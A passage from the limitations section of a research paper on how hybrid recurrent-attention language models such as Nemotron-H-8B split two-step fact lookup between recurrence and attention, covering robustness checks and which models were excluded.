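Some of the findings hold up under modest changes. With a filler sentence after every fact, the entity effect in Nemotron-H-8B was still 0.81 before the last attention layer, and a single layer still accounted for 90% of the rise in the answer effect. In a version modelled on an older set of reading tests, with two linked facts and places as answers, the entity effect was 1.75. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that their account of how transformers look up entries also worked in much longer, open-ended text with the entries scattered through it. Nobody has yet tested the handoff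 in hybrids in text like this.

The requirement that models answer 60% of the prompts also limits which models the findings apply to. Two Zamba2 models and Bamba-9B-v2, all hybrids, missed this threshold and were excluded. The smaller Granite qualified for the main task but not for the memory swap. Models that do poorly on two-step questions may split the computation between recurrence and attention differently, and this could even be why they do poorly.
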